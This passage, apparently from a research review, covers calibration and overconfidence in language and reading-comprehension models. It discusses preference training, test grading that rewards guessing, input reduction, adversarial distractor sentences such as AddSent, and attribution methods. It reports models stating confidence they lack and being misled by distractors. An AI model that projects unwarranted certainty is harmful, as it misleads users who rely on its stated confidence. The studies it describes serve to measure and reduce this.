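$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1,$$

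where $f_k$ is the score of class $k$. In one dimension, two candidates might score $2x$ and $x$. Confidence in the first is 95.3% at $x=3$, 99.75% at $x=6$ and almost exactly 100% at $x=20$, even if all the training data lay between 0 and 1. Dividing the scores by a fixed number, as temperature scaling does, only delays the rise.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit and, as a mild condition, that no two classes have identical linear parts within a region. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It applies even less to text, because a passage is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary and cannot be scaled up. The theorem also does not cover attention or layer normalisation, and BERT and today's language models use both. Layer normalisation rescales each internal vector to a standard size, which prevents the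 unlimited growth that the proof relies on.

The evidence on edited text is mixed. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, character edits that turned familiar words into unknown ones made models less certain. Questions shortened until they are meaningless are closer to the inputs the theorem covers, since they are unlike anything in the training data. The theorem does show that the softmax does not by itself produce low confidence on strange input, so a network has to learn it.

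### Preference training and rewards for correct answers

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to produce replies that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. Calibration often gets worse during this further training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and visibly less so afterwards.

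Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments, with open models of many sizes and four sets of maths and factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

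They attribute the base models' good calibration to the training loss. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence, lowering its confidence on them would lower the loss, so pretraining should already have made that easy improvement. They proved part of this argument and conjectured the rest. The argument requires that the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning violates that condition, and base models that reasoned were indeed poorly calibrated on maths. These models were underconfident, though, because the most common answer was usually right but made up too small a share of the samples.

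Rewards for correct answers remove the incentive to keep probabilities honest. Suppose that, on some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Under the cross-entropy loss, the best a model can do is give A a probability of 0.6. Now let it earn one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. If it chooses A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q,$$

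which is highest at $q=1$. The model should always answer A, and repeated sampling will then show 100% agreement on an answer that is right 60% of the time. Training in practice usually limits how far a model can move from its starting point, so the shift tends to be smaller. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency for a model trained on average reward to put most of its probability on one output. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that this kind of training made models excessively confident in wrong answers, and showed mathematically that the updates that raise accuracy can conflict with those that reduce calibration error.

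Comparisons within one family of models support the idea that the training objective affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with two models trained from it. One had learned from example replies, using the cross-entropy loss, and remained fairly well calibrated. The other had also undergone preference training, on pairs of replies with one marked as better, and was badly miscalibrated.

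*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format. The study tested six open models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base versions, 0.19 for the instruction-tuned versions with a plain prompt, and 0.22 with the chat format. The total increase varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

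Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how likely an answer was to be correct, presenting the same answer either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. One possible source of this confidence is the reward model, the program that scores replies during preference training. They cite earlier work that found reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not those replies are correct.

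### Grading that rewards guessing

The tests that developers use to compare models may add to the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine graded this way and one gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

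Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, and an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9. Below that, declining is the better choice.

The argument explains why a model gives an answer when it has little to go on, but it does not by itself explain a high confidence score. In one of the paper's examples, the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates. The sampling method would have given a low confidence because the dates disagreed, but each reply read like a plain statement of fact, and a reader who saw only one would not know about the disagreement.

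Pretraining contributes errors of this sort too. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes. A calibrated model can make these errors because it spreads its probability over many dates but has to write one of them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, keeps both parts of the argument. It is harder to establish how much the grading of public tests has changed any particular model, since that depends on how closely the developer trained for those tests.

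### How confident are the models of 2026?

Calibration now differs widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.07 for GPT-5 and for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model. A human tester did better than any of them. Anthropic's models improved over successive releases, from 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.10 for Sonnet 4.6, though not at every step. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 83% of the questions correctly but was not the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.09.

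Two models can state nearly the same confidence but differ widely in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models read values from pictures of charts and reasoned with them. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, each in three variants, so small differences mean little.

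Overconfidence was much larger on a far harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model's estimated chance of resolving a conjecture averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of them. It tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it went on to resolve, so the estimates were somewhat useful for ranking the problems. The 51-point gap should not be applied to ordinary questions, because a forecast about an unsolved conjecture is different from confidence in an answer to a reading question.

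### Irrelevant context can raise stated confidence

Confidence can also change when the question and the reasoning stay the same. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (*Reasoning Shift*, first released April 2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B work through 500 competition maths problems. They cut the last 64 tokens from each piece of reasoning and had the model rate its confidence in the partial solution on a ten-step verbal scale. They then put the same reasoning after passages of Shakespeare and asked for a new rating.

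With the problem alone, 62.0% of the solutions got the highest confidence rating, "almost certain". This rose to 68.0% after 128 tokens of Shakespeare and to 90.4% after 16,000. An earlier exchange about an unrelated problem raised it to 78.4%. The reasoning was word for word the same, so better reasoning cannot explain the increase. The plays did not seem to confuse the model. When it mentioned them in its reasoning, it briefly dismissed them as irrelevant.

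The size of the effect depends on the rating scale. When the model rated itself from 0 to 99 instead, the share of top ratings rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%, partly because it was already so high. Rodionov and colleagues ran the confidence test only on this model and did not measure whether its ratings matched its accuracy.

The model's behaviour changed along with its ratings. The researchers cut the end off reasoning it had produced with extra context, then let it continue. It finished within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the Shakespeare and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. With the Shakespeare, it also less often used words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a second check. Across five other models, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare lowered accuracy on olympiad problems by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Irrelevant text can therefore make errors more likely, and in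 at least one model it also raises the stated confidence that a user might rely on to catch them.

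## Do models become more robust if they are trained to be unsure about meaningless questions?

A question-answering model can keep its answer, and most of its confidence, when nearly every word of the question is removed. Extra training can make it less confident in such cases, but in most experiments this did not help it resist distractors or answer questions from new sources. It has worked better to train models to decline complete, sensible questions that the passage does not answer.

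*On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) gives an example from SQuAD. The passage describes a site with three cinemas, including the Classic, the last news cinema in the United Kingdom. A model asked to name the country's only remaining news cinema answers "Classic" with confidence 0.57. When the question is just the word "news", which would not tell a person what to look for, the model gives the same answer with confidence 0.51.

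### How input reduction works

The method that produces such questions is called input reduction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied it to DrQA, a reading-comprehension model that predates BERT. They shortened the question and left the passage alone:

1. Record the model's answer to the full question.
2. Work out how much confidence in that answer would fall without each word.
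3. Delete the word whose loss matters least, as long as the answer stays exactly the same.
4. Repeat until every further deletion would change the answer.

If $f(y \mid x)$ is the model's confidence in answer $y$ to question $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the question without word $i$, the importance of that word is

$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

A negative value means the model becomes more confident without the word. Feng and colleagues also kept up to five partly reduced versions at once, instead of one, to find the shortest possible questions.

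In one of their examples, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, according to the passage. The model answers "Stanford University" throughout.

| Question | Confidence in start word | Confidence in end word |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
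| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

"Broncos" is the first word removed, although it is the only one that identifies the team in the question. Confidence falls only when "Where" is removed.

The reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words. Feng and colleagues took 200 questions that the model had answered correctly and gave the full versions to one group of people and the reduced versions to another. Human F1 was 80.6 on the full questions and 31.7 on the reduced ones.

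### A penalty for confidence on reduced questions

Feng and colleagues blamed poor uncertainty estimates. Ordinary training includes no meaningless questions, so a model never learns to lower its confidence on them. Overfitting late in training also causes high confidence, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because reduction worked about as well on copies of the model saved early in training.

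Their remedy was to continue training on a mixture of ordinary and reduced questions, maximising

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced question and $H$ is the entropy of the model's output. The first term rewards correct answers to ordinary questions. The second rewards spreading the probability widely when the question is a reduced one, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

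The extra training hardly changed accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions, which went from 77.4% to 78.0%. Reduction now stopped at 5.0 words on average, and human F1 on the reduced questions rose to 51.6. For a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on, the original model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91 when only "did" was left. With the extra training, reduction stopped at "spend Astor money on?", with confidence 0.52. Penalising confidence on randomly shortened questions did not have this effect.

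These results show that the model needed more of the question after this training. Feng and colleagues did not test whether it had also become harder to mislead.

### Effects on robustness

Longpre and colleagues tested this by training BERT on six datasets, with and without a similar penalty. They compared F1 on new questions from the same dataset, on 12 evaluation datasets and on adversarial SQuAD. The table gives the change in F1, with 95% intervals where reported.

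| Training data | Same dataset | Other datasets | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −0.8 | −1.5 ± 2.3 | +3.1 |
| HotpotQA | +0.6 | −0.6 ± 1.2 | +1.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Natural Questions | +0.9 | −2.9 ± 3.5 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −1.1 |
| SearchQA | −0.5 | −5.9 ± 2.9 | −4.0 |
| Average | −0.2 | −2.7 ± 1.1 | −0.6 |

The penalty did most harm on unfamiliar datasets. On adversarial SQuAD, the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1 points, while the other five lost 1.4 on average. For those five, the dataset was unfamiliar as well as adversarial, so the SQuAD model is the clearest test of resistance to distractors. Its gain is the best evidence for the penalty, but without a margin of error it is hard to know how much of it was chance.

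Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found no such gain with other kinds of damaged text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD and penalised confident predictions on text damaged in four ways: deleting function words such as "the" and "of", deleting the whole question, shuffling the words within each sentence, and shuffling the sentences of the passage. They ran each experiment three times.

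As intended, combining all four penalties made the models' outputs on damaged text as spread out as possible, except that BERT stayed confident when the sentences were out of order. The penalties did not hurt F1 on ordinary SQuAD, but they did not improve it on AddSent, where BERT went from 50.8 to 50.7 and RoBERTa from 62.6 to 61.9, changes within the variation between runs.

RoBERTa also became much worse on some other datasets. Its F1 fell from 61.8 to 25.3 on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and from 30.7 to 14.4 on SearchQA. The penalty for shuffled sentences caused most of the drop on Natural Questions, where it cut F1 to 17.5 on its own. RoBERTa may have learned to treat any passage that didn't flow like a SQuAD paragraph as damaged. Shuffling sentences is also a questionable choice for this kind of training, because the passage usually still contains the answer.

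Learning to be unsure about one kind of damage often did not carry over to another. After training with deleted questions, BERT was almost as confident as before on text without function words. A model can learn to be unsure by recognising one particular kind of broken text, without reading intact questions more carefully. In adversarial SQuAD, the question is intact and the misleading sentence is fluent, so recognising broken text would help little.

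### Miscalibration or useful signals?

Longpre and colleagues also doubted Feng's explanation. If poor calibration caused the problem, they reasoned, pretrained models such as BERT should suffer less from it, since earlier work had found them better calibrated. But BERT's reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words, compared with 2.0 for DrQA, and in 85% of cases BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the full one.

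The 85% needs some care. At each step, the procedure deletes the word whose loss leaves confidence highest, so it selects for questions on which the model is confident. Random deletion gives a very different picture, as these F1 scores on SQuAD show:

| Question | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 91.2 | 87.7 |
| Reduced | 41.6 | 87.7 |
| Shortened at random to the same length | 26.5 | 26.4 |

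BERT's first two scores are equal by design, because reduction never changes its answer. With randomly chosen words, BERT did no better than people. BERT does need the question, but a few well-chosen words from it are enough to produce the same answer.

The words that are enough for a model to keep its answer are surprisingly consistent across models. Longpre and colleagues measured the overlap between two reduced versions of a question as the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either. Versions from two BERT models that differed only in the random choices made during training overlapped by 57% on average, compared with 14% for randomly shortened questions. When BERT models trained on three other datasets were used to reduce SQuAD questions, the results still had a 39% overlap with the SQuAD model's versions.

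The reduced questions also worked on models that had not produced them. A model trained on one dataset reduced its questions, and a model trained on a different dataset then answered them. On average, the second model's F1 was 46.6% of the way from its score on randomly shortened questions to its score on full ones. For example, if those two scores were 20 and 60, its score on the reduced questions would be about 39.

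Longpre and colleagues concluded that the surviving words may carry useful signals that people cannot read. The transfer between datasets rules out a quirk of SQuAD alone, but models could still be using a shortcut that works in several datasets, such as finding the sentence that contains an unusual word from the question and picking the only name in it. That shortcut would be enough to get from "news" to "Classic".

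The disagreement is partly about what counts as the right answer to "news". If it is still "Classic", the model is right just as often as before, and similar confidence is reasonable. If the right response is that the question makes no sense, any high confidence is a mistake. A user who typed only "news" might have wanted something else, so the second standard seems better in practice. But the cues are often useful, which could explain why suppressing them lowered F1 on other datasets.

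### Sensible questions without an answer

Another approach is to train on complete questions that the passage does not answer. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, made such questions by swapping names. One passage says that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. It gave the same answer with 99% confidence when "Fort Caroline" in the question was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer".

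Training BERT to choose "no answer" for questions with swapped names raised its F1 from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent. The baseline had already trained on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with over 43,000 unanswerable questions, so these gains are in addition to any from those questions.

The same training helped when a shortcut worked in the training data but not in the test data. In one experiment, each training passage contained only one possible answer of the right type, so a model could answer a "how many" question by finding the only number. The test passages contained several such answers. F1 on questions about numbers was 48.0 for ordinary BERT and 58.9 for BERT trained with swapped names.

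The results probably differ from those of the confidence penalties because a question about Robert Oppenheimer looks normal, so a model has to compare the name with the passage to decline it. The same comparison helps the model reject a distractor. On SQuAD 2.0, however, F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions, while it rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones.

In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on the original SQuAD with models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions. At first, these questions seemed to make the models less robust. With a distractor in the passage, RoBERTa scored 70.5 after training on the original dataset and 58.0 after training on SQuAD 2.0.

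The two models made different kinds of errors, though. The distractor turned a right answer into a wrong one on 24.5% of questions for the first model and 8.0% for the second. On another 20.5%, the second model switched from the right answer to "unanswerable". When Tran and colleagues removed that option, the second model's F1 rose to 75.1, above the first model's. This fix requires knowing that every question has an answer. A user who does not know that might still prefer the second model, since a refusal is usually less harmful than a confident error.

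Training on SQuAD 2.0 also seems to have taught the models a new shortcut. Tran and colleagues added sentences to the passages that repeated most of the question but put "not" before an adjective, as in "not independent". The correct answer was still in the passage, yet F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, mostly because the models returned no answer. Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence most similar to the question and return no answer if it does not fit, without checking the rest of the passage.

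### When none of the options is correct

Most multiple-choice models cannot decline to answer. In *Quantifying confidence shifts in a BERT-based question answering system evaluated on perturbed instances*, Shen and Kejriwal (2023) examined how the confidence of one such model, a version of RoBERTa, changes when every option is wrong. They used questions from HellaSwag, about what happens next in a described scene, and from Social IQA, about people's behaviour in everyday situations. In each question, they replaced the correct option with the correct answer to an unrelated question.

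On HellaSwag, the model's average confidence was 0.78 in the correct option and 0.20 in its replacement. The average spread of confidence across the four options fell only from 0.36 to 0.31, so the model usually moved its confidence to one of the other wrong answers, whereas an indifferent model would have divided it about equally among all four. The remaining options were at least related to the scene, so some preference for them is understandable, but not such a strong one.

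Low confidence was therefore a poor sign that a question had been altered. Shen and Kejriwal classified a question as altered if the model's highest confidence in any answer fell below a threshold. This was right 62% of the time on HellaSwag and 55% on Social IQA, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also removed both the question and the scene. On HellaSwag, the model still picked the originally correct option 66% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The options evidently contained clues to the answer. These clues are real signals in Longpre and colleagues' sense, but a model that relies on them is not using the question.

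### Language models

In a smaller test by Shen and Kejriwal, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes declined to give confidence scores. On HellaSwag, it declined for 54% of items with the question and scene removed, but only 13.5% of items with no correct option. On Social IQA, it declined less often for items without a question (3%) than for items with no correct option (13.5%).

The penalty experiments used models that select a span from a passage, so their results may not carry over to models that write free text. Recent studies of shortened prompts offer indirect evidence. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had two open language models condense 60 long prompts to an average of 4% to 25% of their length, depending on the model and method. The replies stayed similar according to an automatic score. But the researchers aimed to keep each prompt's meaning, unlike in input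 reduction, and measured neither confidence nor whether the replies were correct.

How much of a prompt a model can do without depends on the task. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a test of compressed prompts, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no reading questions, rose from 79.4% to 83.2% at the second level of compression. At the same level, its accuracy on GSM8K, which has maths word problems, fell from 82.4% to 46.9%. Removing a single condition from a maths problem can change the answer, so being able to answer a shortened prompt is not in itself a sign of a fault.

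## How is confidence used as a baseline for predicting changed answers?

Ye and colleagues tested whether one can predict, from the original question and passage alone, if an edit will change a model's answer. They mainly wanted to compare attribution methods, which estimate how much each input word, or pair of words, contributes to a prediction. They used the model's confidence in its original answer as a simple baseline. Confidence had some success with HotpotQA questions that connect two facts, did slightly better than chance on adversarial SQuAD, and could not rank HotpotQA yes/no questions at all.

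### From detecting errors to predicting changes

Researchers had already used confidence as a baseline for detecting errors. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured how well a network's largest softmax probability separated right answers from wrong ones. The network already produces this number, so the method needs no extra computation. Its AUC was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.87 on photographs in 100 categories, and 0.82 on film reviews that the network classified as positive or negative.

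The detector was scored by AUC because accuracy can make a useless detector look good. The digit-recognition network misread only 1.69% of the images, so a detector that always predicts "correct" would be right 98.3% of the time without finding any errors. Its AUC would be only 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Predicting whether an answer will change is a different task from predicting whether it is correct. Training pushes confidence towards the probability that an answer is correct for the current text, and the model has no information about how that text will later be edited. Confidence can still help predict changed answers if low-confidence answers are also the ones that change easily.

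### How the test works

Ye and colleagues followed the same procedure for each original example:

1. Form a hypothesis about the model, such as that it compares the nationalities of two people.
2. Write edited versions of the example that would test the hypothesis.
3. Run the model on every version and record a label $z$, which is 1 if the hypothesis held and 0 if it did not.
4. Compute a score from the original example alone and predict $z=1$ if it is above a threshold.

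An original and its edited versions form one set, with a single label.

| Setting | Sets | Edits | Sets with a changed answer | Meaning of $z=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA yes/no | 50 | Replace the facts being compared | 52% | The answer changed at least once |
| HotpotQA bridge | 50 | Add one of two distractors | 56% | The answer never changed |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 276 | Add one of several AddSent distractors | About half | The answer never changed |

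One yes/no question asks whether Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts are both from Germany. The passages describe Walter as German and Eyharts as French. Assigning each man either nationality gives four versions of the passages, and "yes" is correct only when both are German. A model that gives the same answer to all four is therefore not comparing the nationalities.

Bridge questions require using one fact to find another. One asks for the seating capacity of the arena that was home to the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team. The answer in the passage is 3,677. One distractor describes the Tacoma Dome, which seats 10,000. It matches the main part of the question, about seating capacity, but not the part that identifies the arena. Two of the researchers each wrote one distractor for every question.

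The SQuAD experiment used the existing AddSent distractors and included only questions with more than three approved sentences. The RoBERTa model had an F1 of 92.2 on ordinary SQuAD and 68.0 on the adversarial version.

The test is strict because a set is labeled as changed if any one of its distractors changes the answer. If each of four distractors independently has a 15% chance of changing the answer, the answer stays the same for all four only about 52% of the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). A model can therefore fail on nearly half the sets even if most individual distractors don't change its answer.

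### A ten-answer example

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and an edit to each changes five of the answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Outcome after the edit | Confidence in the original answer |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 |
| Changed | 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.80, 0.60 |

Pairing each unchanged answer with each changed one gives 25 pairs, and the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the unchanged answer has higher confidence. The unchanged answer at 0.99 has higher confidence than all five changed answers, the one at 0.97 has higher confidence than four of them, and the other three exceed three, two and one, respectively. That makes 15 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.60.

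Accuracy is measured by predicting that answers with confidence above a threshold will stay the same and that the rest will change. With a threshold of 0.94, three of the five answers above it stay the same and three of the five below it change, so six of the ten predictions are correct. No other threshold beats this 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for making the same prediction every time.

### How attributions become predictions

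Confidence is a single number for the whole answer, so it is the same whatever edit comes next. An attribution method also shows which words the model relied on, and Ye and colleagues turned this into a score suited to each kind of edit:

- For yes/no questions, they added up the attribution on the facts being compared, such as "German" and "French". If these matter to the model, replacing them should change its answer.
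- For bridge questions, they computed the share of the question's attribution that falls on its main part. A high share suggests that a distractor matching only that part will succeed.
- For SQuAD, they measured the attribution on proper nouns and numbers in the question, such as "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". A model that relies on these should be able to reject a distractor about a different event.

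Two of the methods, LIME and SHAP, run the model on many altered copies of the input and fit a linear formula to its outputs. A word's weight in the formula is its attribution. Integrated Gradients instead starts from a blank input, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

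where $x$ is the real input, $x'$ the blank one and $F$ the probability of the answer. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs.

Attributions to single words can hide how the words work together. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose one model outputs $x_1x_2$ and another outputs the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$. When both words are present, Integrated Gradients gives each word 0.5 in both models. Yet removing one word lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the first model and only to 0.5 in the second, so the same edit could change the first model's answer but not the second's.

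*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail to beat random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. This result applies to reasonably flexible types of model, including neural networks, but the methods may still work on particular models and edits.

A reading-comprehension model has to match words in the question with words in the passage, so Ye and colleagues also tested methods that score pairs of words. One of these, attention attribution, applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to attention weights, which control how much the representation of each word draws on every other word. It raises the weights in all layers from zero at once. This can distort the results, because the attention in higher layers depends on what the lower layers produce. Ye and colleagues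 changed one layer at a time and let the model compute the others as usual:

$$R_\ell = W_\ell \odot \int_0^1 \nabla G_\ell(t\,W_\ell)\,dt$$

where $R_\ell$ holds the attributions for layer $\ell$, $W_\ell$ its attention weights, $G_\ell$ is the model's output as a function of those weights alone, $\nabla$ takes the gradient, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Adding the results over all layers gives a score for each pair of words.

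They also tested DiffMask, which learns to hide as much of the input as it can without changing the model's output, and Archipelago, which measures the joint effect of a few words while masking almost everything else.

### Results

| Method | Yes/no accuracy | Yes/no AUC | Bridge accuracy | Bridge AUC | SQuAD accuracy | SQuAD AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 52.0% | – | 56.0% | – | 52.1% | – |
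| Confidence | 64.0% | 0.498 | 66.0% | 0.659 | 58.3% | 0.578 |
| LIME | 72.0% | 0.736 | 74.0% | 0.714 | 67.7% | 0.683 |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 0.705 | 76.0% | 0.750 | 65.9% | 0.683 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0% | 0.752 | 72.0% | 0.779 | 61.6% | 0.611 |
| DiffMask | 66.0% | 0.602 | 68.0% | 0.623 | 57.6% | 0.536 |
| Archipelago | 56.0% | 0.532 | 62.0% | 0.575 | 58.6% | 0.562 |
| Attention attribution | 66.0% | 0.636 | 72.0% | 0.791 | 69.4% | 0.725 |
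| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0% | 0.879 | 78.0% | 0.817 | 70.0% | 0.721 |

The layer-wise method had the highest accuracy in all three settings, and its AUC was statistically significantly higher than the confidence baseline's in each. Archipelago had lower accuracy and AUC than the baseline on bridge questions, and DiffMask had a lower AUC than the baseline on both bridge questions and SQuAD.

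The attribution scores also used information that the confidence baseline did not. For the yes/no questions, the researchers marked by hand the words that the edits would replace, and calculated the score only from attributions involving those words. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of attribution from the benefit of knowing which words will change. A fairer baseline might measure how much hiding the same words lowers confidence.

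In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) had already linked attributions to the success of AddSent. They used Integrated Gradients to find the question words that mattered most to QANet, and expected a distractor to fail if it left out one of these words. For example, for the question "Who was Count of Melfi", a distractor about the mayor of Bracco did not fool the model, but one about the mayor of Melfi did.

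They checked this on 1,000 cases in which the model's original answer was correct. The distractor failed in 63% of cases where it lacked an important noun or adjective from the question, and in 40% of the others. Overall, 492 distractors failed, which implies that about 400 lacked an important word and about 600 did not. Predicting failure whenever an important word is missing, and success otherwise, would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50.8% for always predicting success. This rule uses the distractor's text, which none of the scores in Ye's test could use. Mudrakarta and colleagues did not compare the rule with the model's confidence.

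### Does a poor baseline show overconfidence?

Ye and colleagues noted that the best attributions were over ten percentage points more accurate than confidence on adversarial SQuAD, and took this as evidence that the model was "indeed over-confident in its predictions". The model may be overconfident, but the comparison doesn't show this, because a low AUC means that confidence discriminates poorly, not that it is too high on average.

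The ten-answer example shows the difference. Average confidence is 0.877, but only half the answers survive, so anyone who read confidence as the chance of survival would be too optimistic by 37.7 percentage points. Changing the confidence values can remove either fault while leaving the other in place:

| Confidence values | Average | Answers that survive | AUC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
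| As in the example | 0.877 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| All lowered by 0.377 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.95 if unchanged, 0.804 if changed | 0.877 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar pattern in real networks. The digit network averaged 86% confidence in its wrong answers, yet its AUC for detecting errors was 0.97. The network that classified photographs into 100 categories averaged a lower 66% confidence in its wrong answers, but its AUC was also lower, at 0.87.

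Whether the model is overconfident also depends on what its confidence is used to predict. If all ten original answers in the example are right, an average confidence of 0.877 underestimates the model's accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. The same average would be much too high as a prediction of the share of answers that stay unchanged.

To show that the model was overconfident about survival, Ye and colleagues would have needed to compare its average confidence with the share of answers that survived, but they do not report the average. The claim is plausible, because about half the SQuAD sets contained a changed answer, and a model with an F1 of 92.2 on ordinary SQuAD probably had an average confidence well above 0.5. But the size of the gap between confidence and survival would depend on how strict the test was. Trying more distractors on each question would lower the share of answers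 that survive all of them, making the same model look more overconfident.

### How much of the accuracy is luck?

On the yes/no questions, confidence had an accuracy of 64.0%, well above the majority guess, but its AUC was at chance level. One reason is that Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold after seeing the labels and reported the method's best accuracy. With only 50 sets, even a score unrelated to the label will probably look useful at some threshold.

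The size of this effect can be calculated. Start with a threshold that gives every set the majority prediction, then move it past one set at a time. Each move makes the number of correct predictions go up or down by one. If $M$ of $N$ sets have the majority label and the scores are random, without ties, the chance of reaching at least $M+k$ correct predictions at some threshold is

$$\binom{N}{M+k}\Big/\binom{N}{M}.$$

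For the yes/no questions, $N$ is 50 and $M$ is 26. An accuracy of 64% means 32 correct predictions, so $k$ is 6 and the chance is about 15%. The same calculation for the other settings gives the following results:

| Setting | Majority guess | Random score, best threshold (average) | Confidence | Chance that a random score does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 52.0% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 15% |
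| Bridge | 56.0% | 60.1% | 66.0% | 11% |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 52.1% | 54.3% | 58.3% | 3% |

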